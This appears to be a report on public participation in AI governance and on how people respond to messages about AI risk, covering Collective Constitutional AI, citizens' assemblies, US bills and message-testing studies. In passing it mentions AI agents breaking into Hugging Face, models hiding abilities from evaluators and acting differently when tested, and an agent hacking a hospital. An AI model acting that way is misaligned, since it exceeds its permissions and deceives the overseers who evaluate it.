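Fiorino compared five formal methods: public hearings, ballot initiatives, surveys, negotiated rule-making and citizens' review panels. Surveys can reach people who don't search, but a respondent may form an opinion in the few seconds it takes to answer. Panels reach far fewer people but give them time to hear evidence and change their minds. A sudden rise in searches could still help organisers choose what a panel should discuss.

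### A chatbot trained on public rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, or "constitution". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how they replaced the company's list with one from 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but left out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.

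Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's, casting 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The organisers supplied 21 examples to get them started. They then removed duplicates, offensive statements and rules the model couldn't follow, which cut the list from 1,127 statements to 275. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the shares who agreed:

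score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the minimum score at 0.723.

Multiplying the two groups' approval rates protects the smaller group. Group A had about 65% of the participants. If 90% of group A and 50% of group B liked a rule, 76% of all participants would like it, but it would score only 0.45 and fail. A rule that 86% of each group liked would score 0.74 and pass.

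*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as more democratic but still a kind of majority rule. That is partly right, because the formula protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose 5% of people in each group object to a rule, perhaps because it would make the chatbot worse for people with their disability. If everyone else agrees, the rule still scores 0.90 and passes easily.

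According to Anthropic, about half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in its own, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested, such as age and disability, and did about as well as the other at language and maths. On contentious topics it was more likely to reframe the matter positively than to refuse.

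The effect on Anthropic's products was small. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research. Participants could influence how a chatbot behaved, but the organisers didn't ask them whether Anthropic should build more powerful models, or how fast.

### Panels and global assemblies

Other companies have asked similarly narrow questions. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Most participants thought a chatbot should be able to use a user's past conversations as long as the user knew. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers, then changed parts of its published rules for its models where participants' views differed from them. In both cases, the companies chose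 the questions and were free to ignore the results.

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose people by lottery so that the group resembles the population, then give them evidence and time to discuss it. A European Union panel finished in November 2026 after three months of work. About 150 citizens produced 23 recommendations, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). The subject was democracy in general rather than AI. The European Commission has promised to use the recommendations in its work, but it is too early to say whether it will change anything as a result.

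In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global assembly that would consider how fast companies should develop advanced AI. They compare the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a "stag hunt", a puzzle in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone.

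Suppose a safe, shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing ahead is worth 4 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. The company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments need inspections to establish this, and a witness they all trust. They doubt that inspectors hired by the companies could reassure a rival government, and think an assembly independent of both companies and governments could help.

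The argument depends heavily on those invented payoffs. If a company valued winning the race at 12, it would race even if it were certain its rival would slow down, so a trusted witness wouldn't help. An assembly also couldn't see inside a model without the inspectors, or force anyone to follow its advice. But it could give governments a reason to act that didn't come from a company or a rival country.

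Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, sent recommendations in July 2026 for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance. In September it was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies. These projects have not yet shown that a global public can change the direction of AI development.

### Who decides while few people are watching?

Public support for regulation is broad, but few people rank AI among the country's main problems. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when an issue is a low priority for the public, officials, companies and organised groups largely decide what happens. In November 2025 they expected this to favour rapid development in the United States, citing the technology lobby and new campaign funds for electing legislators who would avoid regulating AI.

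A year later, members of Congress were proposing some fairly strict rules:

| Proposal | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Official approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and binding standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems |

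The descriptions of the first three bills come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and would let states keep stronger laws. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu announced the fourth, a July bill, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

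Trippenbach and colleagues seem to have been wrong about which way the proposals would lean but right about who would drive them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) gives warnings from AI experts and industry executives as the reason to act. Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, says companies and workers in his state had been telling him about the "existential threat to humankind" for years. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, cites recent incidents and warnings from experts.

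None of the four had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. If such bills never pass, companies keep much of the power that Trippenbach and colleagues expected them to have.

Companies are also trying to write the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim's opinion piece, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Most voters would probably never have known about the draft without the leak.

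The White House raises a similar problem. It has been running what amounts to a licensing system for advanced models but had not published the framework as of mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The rules may be good, but people have little reason to accept rules they aren't allowed to read.

### Which public concerns do the bills address?

The bills most closely address two worries that people express in polls: that AI is developing too fast and that humans may lose control of it. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal body limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight. Its sponsors also want emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Most of the act's other measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem.

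The bills do much less for people's everyday worries about AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, mentions public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, but not jobs, privacy or children. The kill switch in the July bill is for developers, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to remove AI summaries from Google.

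The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A hospital could use this rule if an AI agent broke into its computers without being told to. Marta's mother, who got the call in her grandson's cloned voice in the earlier example, probably couldn't use it even if she were American, because the caller intended the fraud. Congress could pass all four proposals and still do almost nothing about most of the worries people search for, though other bills may cover scams or job losses, and a law on frontier models doesn't have to do everything.

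On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (SpaceX's AI division) in San Francisco over AI safety. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. They argue that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They also warn of a permanent loss of control.

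Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) puts biological weapons and cyberattacks in its headline, although the plaintiffs, including Public Citizen, are consumer and online safety groups that might be expected to focus on everyday harms. They may have taken up the experts' concerns because they find them convincing, or because those concerns make a stronger case for a complete halt.

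Nobody elected these groups, but nobody elected the companies' directors either, and a court has to hear both sides in public. The judge can decide whether the companies broke California law, but that won't settle how much risk the public should accept. A freeze would go further than the bills, and people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may want it to slow down rather than stop. A freeze might also delay some job losses, which could matter more to many people than anything in the complaint.

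## How do people respond to warnings about catastrophic risk?

Warnings about catastrophic risk can make people see AI as more dangerous, at least right after they read or hear one. In the largest experiments, such warnings did not consistently make people worry less about present harms. But when Americans had to choose between messages about AI, those about existential risk did worst, and those about jobs and children did best.

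### Eighteen messages about AI

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

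The study used best-worst scaling, in which people choose between messages instead of rating each one separately, so they can't rate every message highly. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling.

The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

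Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once:

| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will take jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| AI chatbots harm children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| AI will help terrorists make weapons | 12 | 30 | −0.18 |
| AI could cause human extinction | 8 | 50 | −0.42 |

The scores add up to zero because respondents choose one best and one worst message in every question, so some messages will score below zero even if all of them are persuasive.

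In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did well, with similar scores, and weapons came in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst. Existential risk had the lowest average, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's summary that it did worst "across all demographics" is too strong.

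Messages about existential risk may still have had an effect despite their low score. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 10% would sign after reading about extinction, and 12% would sign after reading about jobs. The extinction message could score lower than the jobs message in every comparison, even though it doubled the number of signatures.

It also doesn't mean that people ignore catastrophic risk in general. An attack with biological weapons could also be catastrophic, and weapons and cyberattacks were the experts' most common top concern in the Delphi study. Researchers can discuss that danger without mentioning extinction.

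Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably explains little of the gap between the top and bottom themes. But three messages are too few to represent a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

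Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to press for AI regulation, and they favoured everyday themes before they ran the test. But they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to do worse, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

### Would people do what they say?

The test recorded what people thought would make them act, but it didn't ask them to take any action, such as signing a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament, and participants could then sign a real petition. In the second experiment, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

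The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions, but the worst for getting signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects across 15 versions of the conversation was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5, so the two effects may still be related. The result is still a good reason to count signatures instead of asking people whether they would sign.

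Seismic's own focus groups raise a similar doubt about jobs, its most successful theme. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs might therefore lead people to sign up for a course instead of writing to Congress.

### Why did extinction do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, so they may dismiss a message that reminds them of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI improving itself faster and faster seems unrealistic. They also engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

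The test can't separate these explanations, because a message about extinction differs from one about jobs in all three ways and may also be less believable. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

The idea that people avoid reminders of death fits some of the results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than those about inequality. When the focus groups discussed children, they repeatedly mentioned the deaths of the teenagers Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, which had also prompted searches for "AI suicide". Personal reference seems to explain this better, since a parent can easily imagine losing a child.

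People may also have thought about extinction and decided that other problems matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up an earlier survey in which 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities were more important, and many mentioned climate change. Someone who gives that answer isn't necessarily avoiding thoughts of death. In Jain's 2026 poll, most voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction still left it out of their top two issues.

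Making a danger seem closer doesn't always make people more worried. In an experiment with 2,440 participants, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of Americans that AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060 (summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for policies such as retraining. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry, perhaps because it seemed more credible.

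Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when many people may have found a 2026 deadline absurd. Their experiment also tested closeness in time rather than personal relevance, since losing a job is personal whenever it happens. Still, the results suggest that an urgent warning can lose credibility with people who don't believe the date.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature of a message at a time. They could describe the same AI-designed virus as killing people or only closing schools, and as spreading abroad or in the reader's town, and they could include or leave out a forecast of rapid AI progress. If the messages set in the reader's town did better whether or not anyone died, that would support the explanation based on personal reference over the one based on avoidance of death.

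### Do stories about extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of the safety agenda worry that talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

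Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

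The table shows how the existential risk headlines changed people's ratings:

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a big impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The clearest result, in the first row, is that the headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause existential harm. This happened again in the third experiment. The effect was modest, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

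The drop of 0.42 in the last row is the only sign of distraction. It comes from the second experiment and falls just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjust for the many hypotheses they tested. There was no such drop in the third experiment. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction effect is probably small.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as evidence against the distraction claim and argues that worries about AI tend to reinforce each other. The second row gives this some support, because people who read about extinction in the first experiment also became more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm. The smaller rise in the third experiment could be due to chance.

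Participants could rate every harm highly, but governments and funders have to choose between harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the study does not show whether talk of existential risk affects funding and regulatory attention. For example, a legislator could remain just as worried about biased hiring software but spend the whole legislative session on a bill about rogue AI.

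### A talk at Harvard

A single evening can change the risk estimates of people who are willing to attend. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

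*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed surveys both before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

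| How much people already knew about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most, probably because more of what they heard was new to them. The fall among self-described experts came from just two people, so we can conclude very little from it.

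The audience had chosen to spend an evening on this subject, and their answers before the talk showed that they were already worried. Their median estimate was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not tell them to assume companies would be unimpeded. People who would dismiss the book's title probably stayed at home, and hearing the talk might have made them less worried, or just annoyed them.

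Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they weren't convinced. Their estimates would need to have fallen by about 14 points on average to cancel out the rise among the 89 who filled in both. That is unlikely, but a smaller fall would still mean the published average overstates the change.

The survey also had no comparison group. People answered the second time just after hearing the arguments, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and nobody asked them again a month later.

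### Reading about doomsday

Written warnings can change some views about AI but not others. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little effect. In the same study, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterward, they were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that safety testing works.

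The packet had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers, and the result for loss of control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after people read it, which could have hidden a small change.

The fall in confidence in testing could be a problem for researchers who want governments to require safety tests. Participants in the study weren't asked whether they concluded that companies should test their models more carefully or that there's no point in testing them at all.

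*Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot with more striking results. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risk, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But these figures come from asking participants whether they had changed their minds, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess the expected answer. It would be much more reliable to compare participants' answers before and after reading, or to compare them with the answers of a group that read something else.

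### Adding a real incident

In 2026, the market research firm Engagious tested messages that connected present harms to future ones. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down to show how they feel as they listen to a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

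In July, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe with statements from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the statements with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

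The more successful script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then described the Hugging Face attack before turning to catastrophic risk. It ended with specific policies, such as government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the incident itself. Engagious had also dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which hadn't worked because participants who used AI didn't think it applied to them. The new script acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. There was no control group, and the published summary doesn't give the number of participants.

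In the July round, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true more widely, campaigners may be able to win support for testing without convincing people that extinction is possible. They would still have to make people care enough to act on that support.

### Three ways to talk about the risk

Campaigners could lead with everyday harms and mention catastrophe later or not at all. Seismic's test supports this approach, and some policies could address both everyday harms and catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues point to testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which public anger about chatbots and suicide might help bring about. They admit that the same anger could lead only to age limits or parental controls, which would do nothing about a model that hides its abilities from evaluators.

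Researchers who believe AI poses an extinction risk could say so directly. This is the simplest way to express their view, and the public can't weigh a risk that nobody explains. *Big bang, low bar* defends open discussion of existential risk against a *Nature* editorial that dismissed it as fearmongering. The Harvard results suggest a direct argument can persuade interested newcomers, but there is little evidence that it persuades people who aren't interested or leads anyone to act.

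They could also explain both kinds of harm and how they connect. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that people can hear a warning about extinction without losing much of their concern about present harms, and Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Engagious found this approach the most persuasive, though its study had a weak design.

The connection between a present harm and losing control of AI has to be real. When a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager or an agent breaks into another company's computers, the product is behaving in a way its developers didn't intend, and better testing might have caught the problem. Job losses are different, because an AI model could put thousands of people out of work while doing exactly what its developers wanted. A speaker who presents unemployment as an early stage of losing control of AI overstates the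 connection.

The best message depends on the audience. A message about children, for example, probably wouldn't help a researcher brief a minister on biological weapons. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, an online debate about outreach, one participant used Seismic's result to argue that the loudest voices on AI risk are the least likely to reach people who aren't already convinced. Another asked whether public engagement is really what AI safety lacks, and for which audience.

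### Is it honest to use one worry to win support for another?

It can be dishonest for campaigners to lead with everyday harms if their real aim is something else. Suppose a mother signs a petition about chatbots and teenagers. The organisers mainly fear extinction, and they use her signature to lobby for limits on how quickly new models gain abilities, which would do nothing about the chatbot already on her son's phone. She would have good reason to feel used. If she found out, she might also distrust the next warning about AI, even a sound one.

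Defenders of this approach can reply that people often support the same law for different reasons. A doctor and a cyclist can both campaign against car exhaust without deceiving each other. If the organisers use the mother's signature to call for tests of how chatbots respond to distressed teenagers, they are using it for what she wanted. She isn't harmed if they also hope the same inspectors will one day test for more dangerous abilities.

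This reply works only if the policy would be worth having for the reason the campaign gives, even if the organisers are wrong about extinction. They should also be open about their other reasons. Seismic has published its strategy, but few people who see an advert about children and AI will look it up, so the campaign itself would need to mention the wider aim.

Direct warnings can be dishonest too. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% shouldn't talk as if it were certain just because certainty gets more attention.

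### Practical advice

Researchers can start by answering questions in the words people type. Far more Americans search for "cons of AI" than for "AI safety research", so a page titled "AI safety research" will miss many potential readers. A page called "Can AI lie?" could first explain why chatbots make things up, and then explain that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Search counts support the choice of title, but they don't show that the page would change anyone's mind.

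A documented incident may persuade a sceptical audience better than a warning from the head of an AI company, though the evidence for this comes mainly from small tests by Engagious. Anyone describing such an incident should also include the reassuring details, such as OpenAI regaining control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Engagious also found that conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". "Companies should have to report serious incidents" would therefore probably appeal to them more than "we need to regulate AI", and it is also clearer to everyone else what they are being asked to support.

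Hackenburg and colleagues found that effects on opinions were concentrated among people who didn't already support the cause, while effects on behaviour were concentrated among those who did. A campaign should therefore decide whether it aims to change people's minds or to get supporters to act. It could test its messages by randomly assigning people to see different versions or none, then counting how many in each group sign a real petition.
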